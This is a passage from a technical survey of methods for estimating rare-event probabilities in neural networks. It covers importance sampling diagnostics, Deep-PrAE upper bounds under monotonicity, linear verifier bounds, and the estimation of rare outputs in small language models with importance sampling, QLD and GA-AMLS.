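The two results are mathematically consistent. Arief and colleagues show that a tester cannot detect a missed region from the sample, and Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao show that many missed regions are too unlikely to matter. In the table, the proposal stays at (4, 0) and the right edge at 4, while the left edge moves outwards. In every row, the estimate settles near 3.17×10⁻⁵ with a sample relative variance near 4.5.

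| Left edge | True probability | Share missed | True relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.38×10⁻³ | 98% | 4×10¹² |
| −3.5 | 2.64×10⁻⁴ | 88% | 9×10¹³ |
| −4 | 6.33×10⁻⁵ | 50% | 1×10¹⁵ |
| −4.5 | 3.51×10⁻⁵ | 10% | 2×10¹⁵ |
| −5 | 3.20×10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 1×10¹⁵ |
| −6 | 3.17×10⁻⁵ | 0.003% | 2×10¹⁴ |

The true relative variance is a poor guide to the error in a typical run. It is higher when the left edge is at −6, where the estimate is almost exactly right, than at −3, where the estimate is 44 times too low. It falls to an ordinary level, about 10, only when the left edge reaches −12, where k = 3.

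The limit result is also unreliable at a single fixed threshold. Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao give an example equivalent to putting the left edge at −4.04. The single proposal is strongly efficient there because k = 1.01 is above 1, but its estimate is 46% too low. The missed share shrinks as the event becomes rarer, but it drops below 5% only once p falls to about 10⁻⁶⁵.

Many unlikely regions can also add up. If the nearest half-space is at distance 4, one at distance 5 has less than 1% of its probability, but a hundred such half-spaces could together have nearly as much. The theorem doesn't account for this because it keeps the number of dominating points fixed as p goes to zero. A trained network may have hundreds of dominating points at the threshold of interest. For the digit, the regions beyond the first ten points accounted for 8% of p at a noise level of 0.2 and 4% at 0.17.

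Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao present their criterion as a complement to the older ones, which they call safer whenever a full search is possible. They also point out that n, the number of draws, must stay moderate, because more draws from an incomplete mixture eventually produce a hit with a huge weight. This limit doesn't apply to the full mixture, so a tester who doubts its estimate can always take more draws.

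### Checking an estimate

A confidence interval cannot reveal a region that no draw has reached. The two-ReLU network has a high-risk region in each half-plane, while max(x₁, 0) has only the one on the right. Under the proposal centred at (4, 0), both networks give the same hits with the same weights unless a draw reaches the left half-plane. The confidence interval, like any other diagnostic computed from the hits and weights, is then the same for both networks, although it is correct for max(x₁, 0) and wrong for the two-ReLU network. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a related result about the common rule of stopping when the estimated variance is small enough. With high probability, this rule is met by a sample size that depends on the chosen tolerance but not on the problem.

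Repeating the run with the same proposal gives the same answer. Refitting the proposal from different starting points is more useful if the tester compares the locations of the fitted proposals as well as the estimates. In the two-ReLU example, fits centred at (−4, 0) and (4, 0) both give 3.17×10⁻⁵, so the tester can tell only from the locations that there are two regions to add together. If the left edge is at −3 instead, the estimates also differ, by a factor of 43.

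When runs from different starts disagree, the higher estimate is usually more credible. The contributions to an estimate are never negative, so by Markov's inequality an unbiased estimate exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. No similar limit applies to estimates that are too low. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because they may all have missed the same region. If each start has a 10% chance of leading to that region, 20 independent starts all miss it 12% of the time.

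Mixing 10% of the original distribution into the proposal caps every weight at 10 and lowers the true relative variance in the two-ReLU example from 10¹⁵ to about 79,000, which is still five times the value for crude Monte Carlo. In a run of 10,000 draws, there is a 97% chance that none reaches the left half-plane, in which case the estimate is again half the true value. If one draw does reach it, the estimate is about 16 times the true value. Choi and Glynn likewise find that such a mixture helps only at very large sample sizes. The mixture works better when the missed region is fairly likely. With the left edge at −3, a run of the same size has a 74% chance of reaching the region at least once.

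Test events of known probability can reveal regions that a proposal misses. The tester can reuse the draws to estimate P(x₁ ≤ −4), which is known to be 3.17×10⁻⁵, without running the predictor again. The proposal centred at (4, 0) gives an estimate of zero. But it also fails this test for the network max(x₁, 0), where missing that region does not affect the risk estimate, so a failure only identifies a region to check. With ten inputs and 10,000 draws, the same kind of proposal would on average give zero for about 14 of the 20 half-spaces at distance 4 along the axes.

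Another option is to lower the threshold until the event is common enough for crude Monte Carlo. At γ = 2, the two-ReLU network has p = 0.0455, so 10,000 ordinary runs give about 455 hits, whereas the right half-plane alone would give about 228. This check works only if the missed region holds a noticeable share of the probability at the lower threshold. It would fail on Kanjilal and Bect's example from the section on splitting, where the region x₁ ≥ 4 holds 99% of the final probability. If the threshold is lowered by 0.3, the dangerous set becomes x₁ ≥ 3.7 or x₂ ≥ 2, and the part with x₁ ≥ 3.7 holds only 0.5% of its probability.

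To bound the missed probability directly, the tester can draw N inputs from the original input distribution and count those that are dangerous at the original threshold but lie outside the half-spaces the proposal covers. If there are none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that the missed regions add less than 10% to an estimate of 3.17×10⁻⁵ takes about 950,000 runs, and the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the estimate.

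## Upper bounds when the predictor stands in for an unknown system

The predictor may be a network trained to recognise the inputs that cause danger in another system, such as a simulator or a vehicle. Bai and colleagues give an example with a hospital queue. The estimate can then be wrong even if the sampling is perfect, because the network may label dangerous inputs as safe.

Let S be the set of inputs that are dangerous for the real system and p its probability. The network computes a score ĝ(x), and the inputs with ĝ(x) ≥ κ form the learned set S̄, which has probability p̄. If sampling gives the estimate p̂, its error is

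p̂ − p = (p̂ − p̄) + (p̄ − p).

More draws reduce only the sampling error p̂ − p̄. A confidence interval computed from them leaves out the learning error p̄ − p.

### Small classification errors and tiny probabilities

Suppose the two-ReLU network with γ = 4 is the unknown system, and a classifier puts the edges of the two dangerous half-planes at ±4.1 instead of ±4. The classifier is 98% accurate on inputs drawn uniformly from the square between −5 and 5, but p̄ is 4.13×10⁻⁵, 35% below the true 6.33×10⁻⁵. With the edges at ±3.9, p̄ is 52% too high. The same misplacement causes a larger relative error when the event is rarer. At γ = 10, placing the edges 0.1 too close to the origin makes p̄ 2.7 times the true value, and placing them 0.1 too far away makes it 64% too low.

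Accuracy under the original input distribution is even less informative. In this example, a classifier that labels every input safe is right 99.994% of the time, but its estimate of p is zero.

### How Deep-PrAE builds an outer set

Some learning error is unavoidable, but under one assumption an analyst can control its direction. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proposed a method called Deep-PrAE that aims for a learned set containing all of S, so that p̄ is at least p. It needs only a safe-or-dangerous label from each run of the system. The steps are:

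1. Draw n₁ inputs from a broad distribution, such as a uniform one over a box, and run the system on each.
2. Train a ReLU network ĝ to separate the dangerous samples from the safe ones.
3. Form the hull H of the safe samples, which consists of every input that is no higher than some safe sample in every coordinate.
4. Set κ to the smallest value of ĝ anywhere outside H, so that S̄ contains everything outside H.
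5. Find the dominating points of S̄ with the mixed-integer search, and estimate p̄ from n₂ draws of the mixture proposal.

The usual threshold for such a classifier is κ = ½, and step 4 typically lowers it. Step 5 requires no further runs of the real system, because membership of S̄ depends only on the network. This helps when each run is expensive.

Step 3 assumes that S is orthogonally monotone, meaning that if x is dangerous and x′ is at least as large as x in every coordinate, then x′ is dangerous too. Arief and colleagues state this assumption for inputs with non-negative coordinates, and the analyst can flip or shift coordinates so that danger increases as they grow.

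S̄ contains S because H contains no dangerous inputs. For any x in H, some safe sample x̃ is, by construction, at least as large as x in every coordinate. If x were dangerous, x̃ would also be dangerous by monotonicity, but running the system showed that x̃ is safe. S therefore lies outside H. Step 4 puts everything outside H into S̄, so S ⊂ S̄ and p ≤ p̄. The bound holds for any number of samples and any classifier, though a poorly trained classifier makes it loose.

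The decision tree from the section on optimisation has a monotone dangerous set, x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 3, with p = 3.07×10⁻⁵ for standard Gaussian inputs. Suppose the safe samples include (1.9, 5) and (5, 2.9), and no other safe sample enlarges the hull H. The inputs outside H are those with x₁ > 1.9 and x₂ > 2.9, and those with a coordinate above 5. Their total probability is 5.41×10⁻⁵, so the upper bound is 76% above the true value. Without the sample (5, 2.9), the bound would be 0.029, more than 900 times p. The method therefore needs safe samples near every part of the boundary, including parts that are very unlikely under the original distribution, which is why step 1 samples from a broad distribution.

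The box also keeps the bound from falling below the probability that an input has a coordinate above the box's upper edge. No safe sample lies beyond that edge, so all such inputs are outside H and count as dangerous. In step 4, the output of a ReLU network may decrease without limit in some directions. The analyst then has to restrict the minimisation to a bounded region and add the probability outside that region to the bound.

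### Why train a classifier at all

The complement of H is already a valid outer set, and an analyst could apply importance sampling to it directly. Arief and colleagues call this the lazy learner. However, H has a staircase-shaped boundary, and each step can produce its own dominating point. Each additional dominating point adds a component to the sampling distribution, which leaves fewer draws for the others. The online appendix of *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* constructs a two-dimensional case in which the true set has one dominating point but the lazy learner can need arbitrarily many, given enough samples.

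A network replaces the staircase with a boundary made of fewer flat pieces. A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ pieces, which allows about four million dominating points for the 22 hidden units in the paper's random-walk experiment. A small network usually has far fewer pieces near its boundary, but the bound alone does not show that the mixed-integer search is feasible.

The same construction, reversed, gives a lower bound. If x is dangerous, then by monotonicity so is every point above it. The analyst collects the regions above the dangerous samples and raises κ until the learned set fits inside them. In the tree example, the single dangerous sample (2.1, 3.1) gives a lower bound of 1.73×10⁻⁵. The two bounds place p between 1.73×10⁻⁵ and 5.41×10⁻⁵, before any allowance for sampling error. The width of this range reflects how well the first stage located the boundary, which a confidence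 interval from the second stage cannot measure.

### The relaxed efficiency certificate

Arief and colleagues say that an estimator has an efficiency certificate if, for given ε and δ between 0 and 1,

P(|p̂ − p| > εp) ≤ δ

with a number of runs that grows only polynomially in log(1/p). The relaxed efficiency certificate keeps the run count and drops one side:

P(p̂ − p < −εp) ≤ δ.

An estimator with this property rarely falls more than a fraction ε below the truth, but it may be far above it.

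To see why Deep-PrAE qualifies, fix the first-stage samples, so that S̄ is a fixed set. Since p̄ ≥ p, an estimate below (1 − ε)p is also below (1 − ε)p̄. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p) ≤ P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p̄) ≤ RE²/(n₂ε²),

where RE is the relative error of one draw as an estimate of p̄. As before, n₂ ≥ RE²/(δε²) draws are enough. If the learned set meets the conditions of the efficiency theorem for mixtures, RE² grows at most polynomially and so does n₂. The first stage can have a fixed size, because the containment S ⊂ S̄ holds for any n₁.

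The answer "p̂ = 1", given without running anything, also satisfies the certificate. An upper bound is useful to a safety engineer only if it is reasonably close to p, which the certificate does not guarantee.

### How loose the bound can be

The appendix to *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* does limit the looseness, but in a form that is hard to use. It first shows how much of the safe region the hull covers. Suppose the first-stage samples are uniform over a box with side M in d dimensions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hull contains every safe input that remains safe when all its coordinates rise by t, where

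t = 3M · ((log n₁ + log(1/δ))/n₁)^(1/d).

In two dimensions, with a box of side 10, 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, t is about 1.05. If the true edge is at 4, moving it to 2.95 raises the probability of a half-plane by a factor of 50. In the random-walk experiment, with ten inputs, a box of side 8 and 17,500 samples, t is 11.6. That exceeds the side of the box, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. Halving t takes roughly 2^d times as many samples, or about a thousand times in ten dimensions.

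For the trained network, a second theorem bounds the probability of S̄ \ S, the safe inputs that the learned set wrongly includes, in terms of the classifier's training loss and how steeply its output changes. But the theorem measures this probability under the first-stage distribution, while the looseness of the upper bound depends on the distribution of X. A thin strip can therefore hold 2% of a uniform sample and add 52% to the estimate, as in the example with edges at ±3.9.

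If the tester can run the system more times, they can remove the learning error by running it on the second-stage draws and counting only the dangerous ones. The estimate is then unbiased for p, and the weights remain bounded at every dangerous input because S lies inside S̄. The second moment is at most the largest weight times p. Relative to p², this limit is larger than the corresponding one for p̄ by the factor p̄/p. The correction therefore needs at most about 44% more draws if p̄ is 44% too high, but it could be impractical if p̄ is a thousand times too high.

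### Experiments with known answers

We can compare the results of two experiments in the appendix with a reference value. The first uses a random walk of ten Gaussian steps, like the one in the section on shifting the input distribution, and the event is that the walk exceeds 11 at some point. Here Deep-PrAE receives only the labels, not the structure of the walk. The event set is monotone because raising any step raises every later position.

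The classifier had four hidden layers with 8, 8, 4 and 2 units, and the two stages used 30,000 samples in total. Deep-PrAE's estimates were all valid upper bounds, at most 2.5 times the target. Their relative errors were below 5%, compared with 15% for crude Monte Carlo with a million runs. Using more than half of the samples (17,500) in the first stage gave a tighter bound.

The 5% figure describes only sampling error, so it is not directly comparable with the 15%. A bound 2.5 times the target is off by 150%, and a tester who can do a million runs will learn more from crude sampling. Deep-PrAE makes sense here only if a million runs are impractical, since it used at most 17,500 labelled runs in the best setting.

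The other experiment has non-Gaussian inputs. Six independent random quantities, three exponential and three generalised Pareto, have to sum to more than 140. The Pareto variables are heavy-tailed and cannot be tilted. The appendix avoids this by replacing each input Xᵢ with

Yᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(Xᵢ)),

where Fᵢ is the distribution function of Xᵢ and Φ that of a standard Gaussian. Each Yᵢ is then standard Gaussian. Both functions are increasing, so the transformation preserves monotonicity as well as the probability, although the flat boundary of the original set becomes curved.

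A hundred million crude runs gave a reference value of 1.23×10⁻⁵. One input accounts for most of it: the widest Pareto variable exceeds 135 on its own with probability 10⁻⁵. Deep-PrAE trained its network on 5,000 uniform samples, and the network classified about 77% of inputs correctly before step 4. With a total of 500,000 samples per method, the results were:

| Method | Error of the estimate | Reduction in apparent relative error against crude Monte Carlo |
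|---|---|---|
| Deep-PrAE | 44% too high | 95.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 66% too low | 93.4% |
| Multilevel splitting | 48% too low | 93.5% |

The apparent precision was nearly the same for all three methods, so it did not show that two of the estimates were too low. Deep-PrAE's estimate was also the closest in relative terms, too high by a factor of 1.4, while the others were too low by factors of 2.9 and 1.9.

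With 500,000 runs, crude Monte Carlo would average about six hits and have a relative standard error of 40%, similar in size to Deep-PrAE's bias. Counting only runs of the real system favors Deep-PrAE, which needed 5,000 of them. Crude Monte Carlo would average 0.06 hits in that many runs.

### The two-dimensional set and the ball

The main two-dimensional experiment involves a much rarer event. According to the code repository, safeai-lab's *Deep-PrAE*, the two inputs have mean 5 and variance 0.25, sigmoid functions define the event, and the framework handles probabilities as small as 10⁻²⁴. For a half-space, that probability puts the boundary about ten standard deviations from the mean. Single-Gaussian cross-entropy and splitting both gave estimates that were too low in this test, as the previous section described. According to the appendix, Deep-PrAE avoids the underestimation seen with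 these two methods in the paper's earlier examples.

At that distance, even a valid upper bound can be loose in relative terms. If the learned edge is half a standard deviation too close, the computed probability rises by a factor of more than 100. Whether this matters depends on the decision. A regulator who requires p below 10⁻⁹ would accept either 10⁻²⁴ or 10⁻²².

In the five-dimensional ball experiment, also from the previous section, the coordinates have variance ½. The true set has infinitely many dominating points, but the learned set has finitely many because a ReLU network's boundary consists of finitely many flat pieces, so the mixture can cover them all. However, the outer approximation includes some safe inputs, which raises the bound. If the learned safe region reached only 4.5 from the centre in every direction, instead of the true radius of 4.75, the bound would be 8.6 times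 too high.

The outside of a ball is not monotone over the whole space, because raising a coordinate from −5 to 0 can make a dangerous input safe. But if the signs of the coordinates are fixed, moving coordinates away from zero never makes a dangerous input safe, so the hull argument works separately in each of the 32 sign combinations.

The chi-square distribution also gives an exact answer for this example, p = 1.37×10⁻⁸ at radius 4.75. Arief and colleagues report 1.18×10⁻⁸, which is 14% lower. An estimate could therefore exceed their value and look like an upper bound, yet still be slightly below the true probability.

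### When monotonicity is plausible

In some systems, monotonicity follows from the equations. A longer service time cannot shorten later waits in the single-server queue, and a larger loss on one asset increases the loss of a portfolio that holds it. An image classifier is typically not monotone, because brightening a pixel may raise or lower the score of a wrong class, depending on the other pixels.

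The two-ReLU network violates the assumption because its left half-plane becomes safe as x₁ rises from −4 to 0. If the tester ignores this and has (3.9, 5) as a safe sample, the hull covers most of the left half-plane. The region outside the hull then has probability 4.84×10⁻⁵, so the supposed upper bound is 24% below the true p. A trained classifier might still include the left half-plane, because the first stage would have found dangerous samples there, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

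The first-stage samples can be used to check monotonicity without drawing more. A single dangerous sample that lies below a safe one in every coordinate disproves it. The check weakens as inputs are added, since fewer pairs of samples are comparable. For uniform samples, half of all pairs are comparable in two dimensions, but only one in 16,384 in fifteen. Ten thousand samples in fifteen dimensions still give about 3,000 comparable pairs, though many will have the same label and so cannot reveal a violation.

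The journal version relaxes the assumption to allow holes, which are pockets of safe inputs above dangerous ones. The analyst discards every safe sample that has a dangerous sample below it and builds the hull from the rest. If every point of a hole lies far enough from the boundary of the union of the dangerous set and its holes, then with probability at least 1 − δ no sample from a hole remains, and the relaxed certificate still holds. This does not help with the two-ReLU network, because nearly all its safe samples lie above some dangerous sample on the left. Hardly any would remain, and the bound would be close to 1.

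The driving experiment is a harder case to judge. One car follows another, and every four seconds a random number changes the lead car's throttle or braking, for fifteen random inputs in all. The following car is on autopilot. Its acceleration is

2γ · (1 − (v/30)⁴ − (s*/s)²),

but never below −2γ metres per second squared, where v is its speed, s the gap to the lead car and s* the gap it tries to keep. The parameter γ thus sets the limits on acceleration and braking, and crashes become rarer as it rises. In one simulated crash, the lead car brakes repeatedly until it is slowing faster than the follower can, and they collide after 23 seconds.

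The appendix supports monotonicity with plots of randomly sampled points at γ = 1 and γ = 2. Each plot varies two of the first five inputs and holds the other thirteen constant. The crash region looks monotone in every plot. Harder braking by the lead car usually brings the cars closer to a crash, but early braking also slows the follower, which might prevent a crash that later braking would otherwise cause. Plots of two inputs at a time could easily miss such a case. The autopilot is a short formula. A camera-based driving network could respond to its inputs far less regularly, so the monotonicity assumption would need new evidence there.

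Deo and Murthy's stretching method runs the real system on every weighted draw, so it has no learning error. Deep-PrAE needs far fewer runs but guarantees only an upper bound on the probability.

### Analytic bounds on a network's probability

A random sample is not the only way to bound p̄ in step 5. The linear bounds that verifiers such as α,β-CROWN calculate can also limit the probability. Suppose ĝ(x) ≤ wᵀx + b for every x in a box B. An input in the learned set then either lies outside B or has wᵀx + b ≥ κ, so

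p̄ ≤ P(wᵀX + b ≥ κ) + P(X ∉ B).

When X is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the first term is the probability that a standard Gaussian is at least (κ − b − wᵀμ)/√(wᵀΣw). PROVEN, a verification method from 2019, derives probabilistic guarantees from linear bounds of this kind.

In the two-ReLU network, let x₁ range from −5 to 5. The standard linear upper bounds on the two units are (x₁ + 5)/2 and (5 − x₁)/2. They add up to 5 everywhere, which is above the threshold of 4, so the probability bound is 1. Splitting the box at x₁ = 0 leaves only one active unit in each half, so the linear bounds are exact and the total is 6.39×10⁻⁵, less than 1% above p.

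Larger networks need many more cuts, and any remaining slack has a large effect in the tail. If the linear function exceeds the true output by 0.4 where the threshold is 4, the bound for a single half-plane is five times too high. However, the bound has no sampling error and cannot miss a dangerous region of the network. Computing it requires the network's weights, and it applies only to p̄. When the network stands in for a vehicle, a bound on p also requires an assumption about the vehicle, such as monotonicity.

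## Random prompts to a language model and estimates made from activations

A language model fits the form P(g(X) ≥ γ) when the prompt is random and the event is a fixed property of the model's output. The model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Suppose it always outputs the token with the highest logit. For a target token t, let

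g(x) = M_t(x) − max over i ≠ t of M_i(x),

where M_i(x) is the logit of token i after the prompt x. Apart from ties, the model outputs t exactly when g(x) ≥ 0.

Most of the earlier geometry does not apply to prompts because they are discrete. There are no smooth density contours or dominating points, and the smallest possible change to a prompt replaces a whole token. A vocabulary of 48,262 tokens gives more than 10¹⁴⁰ prompts of 30 tokens. Language models also contain smooth functions and products that a mixed-integer program with linear constraints cannot represent exactly, so an exact search is infeasible. Importance sampling is still unbiased, because the proof holds for sums as well as integrals, but the proposal can no longer be a shifted Gaussian.

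Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for this problem. They cared about outputs that never appear in training because a deployed model may receive far more prompts than it saw in training, and because a change in the kind of prompt, especially a deliberate one, can make a rare output common.

### The benchmark

The benchmark has eight input distributions. Within each one, all prompts have the same length, which is between 21 and 34 tokens depending on the distribution, and every token is drawn independently. One distribution produces hexadecimal strings, another produces Spanish words, and a third produces fragments of Python code that always end in a colon. Most of the prompts are meaningless, but their exact probabilities are known, which is necessary for computing the importance weights.

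Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts and counted how often the model output each token. They picked up to 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to about 65,536 model calls per target. With that many calls, crude Monte Carlo would average at most 0.66 hits per target.

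### Two proposals for tokens

The first method keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. If fᵢ is the original distribution of the token in position i, the proposal is

qᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ fᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T),

where T is a tuning constant. The score sᵢ(xᵢ) is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to the choice of token xᵢ in position i, so it estimates how much that token raises the logit. The average is over prompts from the proposal, which itself depends on the scores. The program therefore alternates between the two, drawing 256 batches of 256 prompts and updating a moving average of the gradients after each batch. Every batch gives an unbiased estimate, because its proposal depends only on earlier batches, and the result is the average over batches.

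A proposal that samples each token independently cannot capture interactions between tokens. Suppose the model outputs t only when the last two tokens are the same, and all tokens are equally likely. The proposal can make one matching pair more likely, but it then undersamples the others, much as a single Gaussian undersamples one side of the two-ReLU network.

The second method scores the whole prompt at once:

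q(x) ∝ f(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T).

The program samples from q with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each move picks a random position and proposes a new token there, favouring tokens that the gradient suggests will raise the target's logit. The weight of a prompt is then proportional to exp(−M_t(x)/T), and the estimate is

p̂ = Σ over hits of exp(−M_t(x)/T) / Σ over all samples of exp(−M_t(x)/T).

The paper's pseudocode gives the inverse of this weight, but the formula in its text is correct. The denominator depends heavily on prompts with a low target logit, which the walk rarely visits. If the walk misses them, the estimate is too high. Wu and Hilton report that most of the error came from other steps.

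### Recombining activations

Both methods return zero unless they find a prompt that triggers the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the hash as a random 256-bit number gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for each output.

Their quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) therefore works with activations, the numbers that the model computes internally. The last activation vector has 512 entries, and a fixed matrix turns it into the logits. The method has five steps:

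1. Run n random prompts and record the last activation vector for each.
2. Subtract the mean and apply a linear map that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, with variance 1. This is called whitening.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the model would output t, and let d be its direction.
4. Split each sampled vector into a component a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the fraction of the n² combinations for which t has the highest logit.

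If the activations were Gaussian, the vector in step 3 would be the dominating point of the event. One point would be enough, because the region where t has the highest logit is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. Convexity also makes step 5 fast, because for each b the values of a that lead to t form an interval. The program can sort the a's and count those in the interval without listing all n² pairs.

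A simple case shows how much recombination can help. Let a and b be independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let the event be αa + βb ≥ c with α² + β² = 1 and neither coefficient negative. The largest of n draws is about √(2 log n), so the best combination reaches about (α + β)√(2 log n). Setting this equal to c and using p ≈ exp(−½c²) gives

n ≈ p^(−1/(α+β)²).

QLD needs p^(−1/2) samples if both parts matter equally, or about 32,000 for p = 10⁻⁹. If only one part matters, it needs 1/p samples, which is no better than crude Monte Carlo.

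QLD treats a and b as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. This can make QLD overestimate the probability. Suppose (a, b) is equally likely to be (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) or (0, −5). The two numbers are uncorrelated and never add up to 10, yet one in 16 recombinations does. QLD can also underestimate. Suppose both numbers are usually 0, but in one draw in a thousand both are nonzero, each being 5 or −5 with an independent random sign. Their sum is 10 with probability 1/4,000, but recombination gives 1/4,000,000. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, QLD improved with more samples but levelled off at a higher loss than importance sampling, which suggests that such a bias remained.

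### Scores after a fit

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two numbers and penalises underestimates more. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss. To avoid this, they replaced each p̂ with A·p̂^C + B and chose the three constants separately for each method and distribution to minimise the loss. They left out one target at a time and scored it with constants fitted to the others.

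Both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average. For the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 with Metropolis–Hastings, 1.92 with independent tokens and 2.16 with QLD. The best constant answer, which ignores the target, had a loss of 2.62. The independent-token method did best on the one-layer model, and Wu and Hilton attribute the change in ranking to stronger interactions between tokens in larger models.

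They also report average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. The table converts these into a typical factor by which an estimate missed the reference value, again after a fit.

| Model | Best constant | QLD | Independent tokens | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The best method for the four-layer model reduced the typical error from a factor of 14 to a factor of 5. Its estimates are useful for ranking targets, but much less accurate than those in the Gaussian examples, which had standard errors of 10%.

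Giving each method the same budget per target also favours importance sampling when there are many targets, because QLD can reuse the same 65,536 prompts for every target while importance sampling needs new ones for each. For 256 targets, importance sampling uses 16.8 million prompts. With that many prompts, crude Monte Carlo would average 168 hits for a target with p = 10⁻⁵, but only 0.017 for one with p = 10⁻⁹.

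### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply multilevel splitting to the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method, GA-AMLS, moves activation vectors instead of prompts, so it can take small steps in a continuous space. The score is the margin g, computed by passing an activation through the model's final normalisation and the matrix that produces the logits.

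The population has 2,000 activation vectors. At each level the algorithm keeps roughly the top 40% and moves every copy by 900 Langevin steps. For p = 10⁻⁹ this takes about 23 levels. A step from u proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h)·ξ,

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise, h sets the step length and π is an assumed density for the whitened activations. In the image-classifier method of Tit and colleagues, the gradient pointed towards the event. Here it pulls samples back towards typical activations, and only the rising levels push them towards the event.

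Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a model's activations, so the algorithm uses a density π as an approximation. Parulekar and Liu give every whitened coordinate an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The algorithm estimates the event's probability under π, so even perfect sampling would leave the error from this approximation. Some of the sampled activations may also not correspond to any prompt.

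The choice of density strongly affects the estimates. In a test with 12 hexadecimal targets on the two-layer model, a Gaussian density gave 11 estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. A Student's t density gave one such estimate with five degrees of freedom and none with three. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to heavier tails, but the variance may also contribute. In the published algorithm, each coordinate has variance 5/3, while whitened activations have variance 1. Along a direction that mixes many coordinates, the heavy tails largely average out but the extra variance remains. An event six standard deviations out under the Gaussian density would be about 1,700 times more likely with the larger variance.

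Repeating a run doesn't reveal these errors. In most settings, five runs on the same target agreed closely, with a median standard deviation of at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Across targets, the standard deviation of the error was between 0.7 and 3.1 on the same scale, so errors of a factor of ten or more were common. The Markov chains appeared to mix well, so π is probably the main cause of the errors.

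### Scores without a fit

Parulekar and Liu object that Wu and Hilton's fit uses the reference probabilities, which a tester would not have. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero:

p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give almost the same loss. The small constant ε limits the loss when an estimate is zero, and an optional extra weight emphasises the rarest targets. The table gives the average losses of the raw estimates for α = 1.5, without that weight.

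| Model | Metropolis–Hastings | Independent tokens | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

The two importance sampling methods, which won the earlier comparison, now come last because they often return zero. In that comparison, the fit replaced those zeros with a reasonable positive number. The earlier ranking therefore reflects how well a method does after calibration against known answers, and is a poor guide to the raw estimates a tester would get. Parulekar and Liu also improved QLD's results by correcting an error in its public code.

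The size of the new losses depends partly on ε. At the ε used in this comparison, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,400 for a target with p = 10⁻⁵ and about 30 for one with p = 10⁻⁹. The average losses for importance sampling therefore depend mainly on how often it estimates zero for the more common targets.

The comparison also omits the constant baseline that Wu and Hilton included. Every target lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a constant answer of 10⁻⁷ is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, and its loss is at most 16.2. GA-AMLS's average loss is higher than that for all three models. If the targets were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the constant's average loss would be about 5. A constant cannot replace an estimator, because choosing it requires knowing the range in advance and it cannot rank the targets. But its lower loss shows that some of GA-AMLS's errors are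 very large.

The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS reverses when the loss penalises underestimates heavily. With α = 2, QLD has the lower average loss for all three models because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu recommend choosing the estimator based on whether underestimating or overestimating is worse.

The reference values are also uncertain. A target with p = 10⁻⁹ averages 4.3 hits in 2³² prompts, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed targets with fewer than 20 hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently. Among targets with at least 2,000 hits, QLD had lower loss than GA-AMLS in the two- and four-layer models.

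GA-AMLS also takes a lot of computation. On the two-layer model, one estimate took about seven minutes and roughly 3×10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, about as many as running eight million ordinary prompts. Estimating all 256 targets would take as much computation as running two billion prompts, nearly half the number used to produce the reference values. GA-AMLS would compare better with crude sampling on a larger model, because it repeatedly evaluates only the last step of the network, while crude sampling has to run all of it.

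### Cumulants in place of samples

QLD and GA-AMLS still need activations from random prompts. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a particular network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. (Wilson Wu is not the Gabriel Wu of the language-model benchmark.) They study fully connected networks with n units per layer, standard Gaussian inputs, and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/n. If the network's last step outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the average output is the probability that the input to that step exceeds the threshold.

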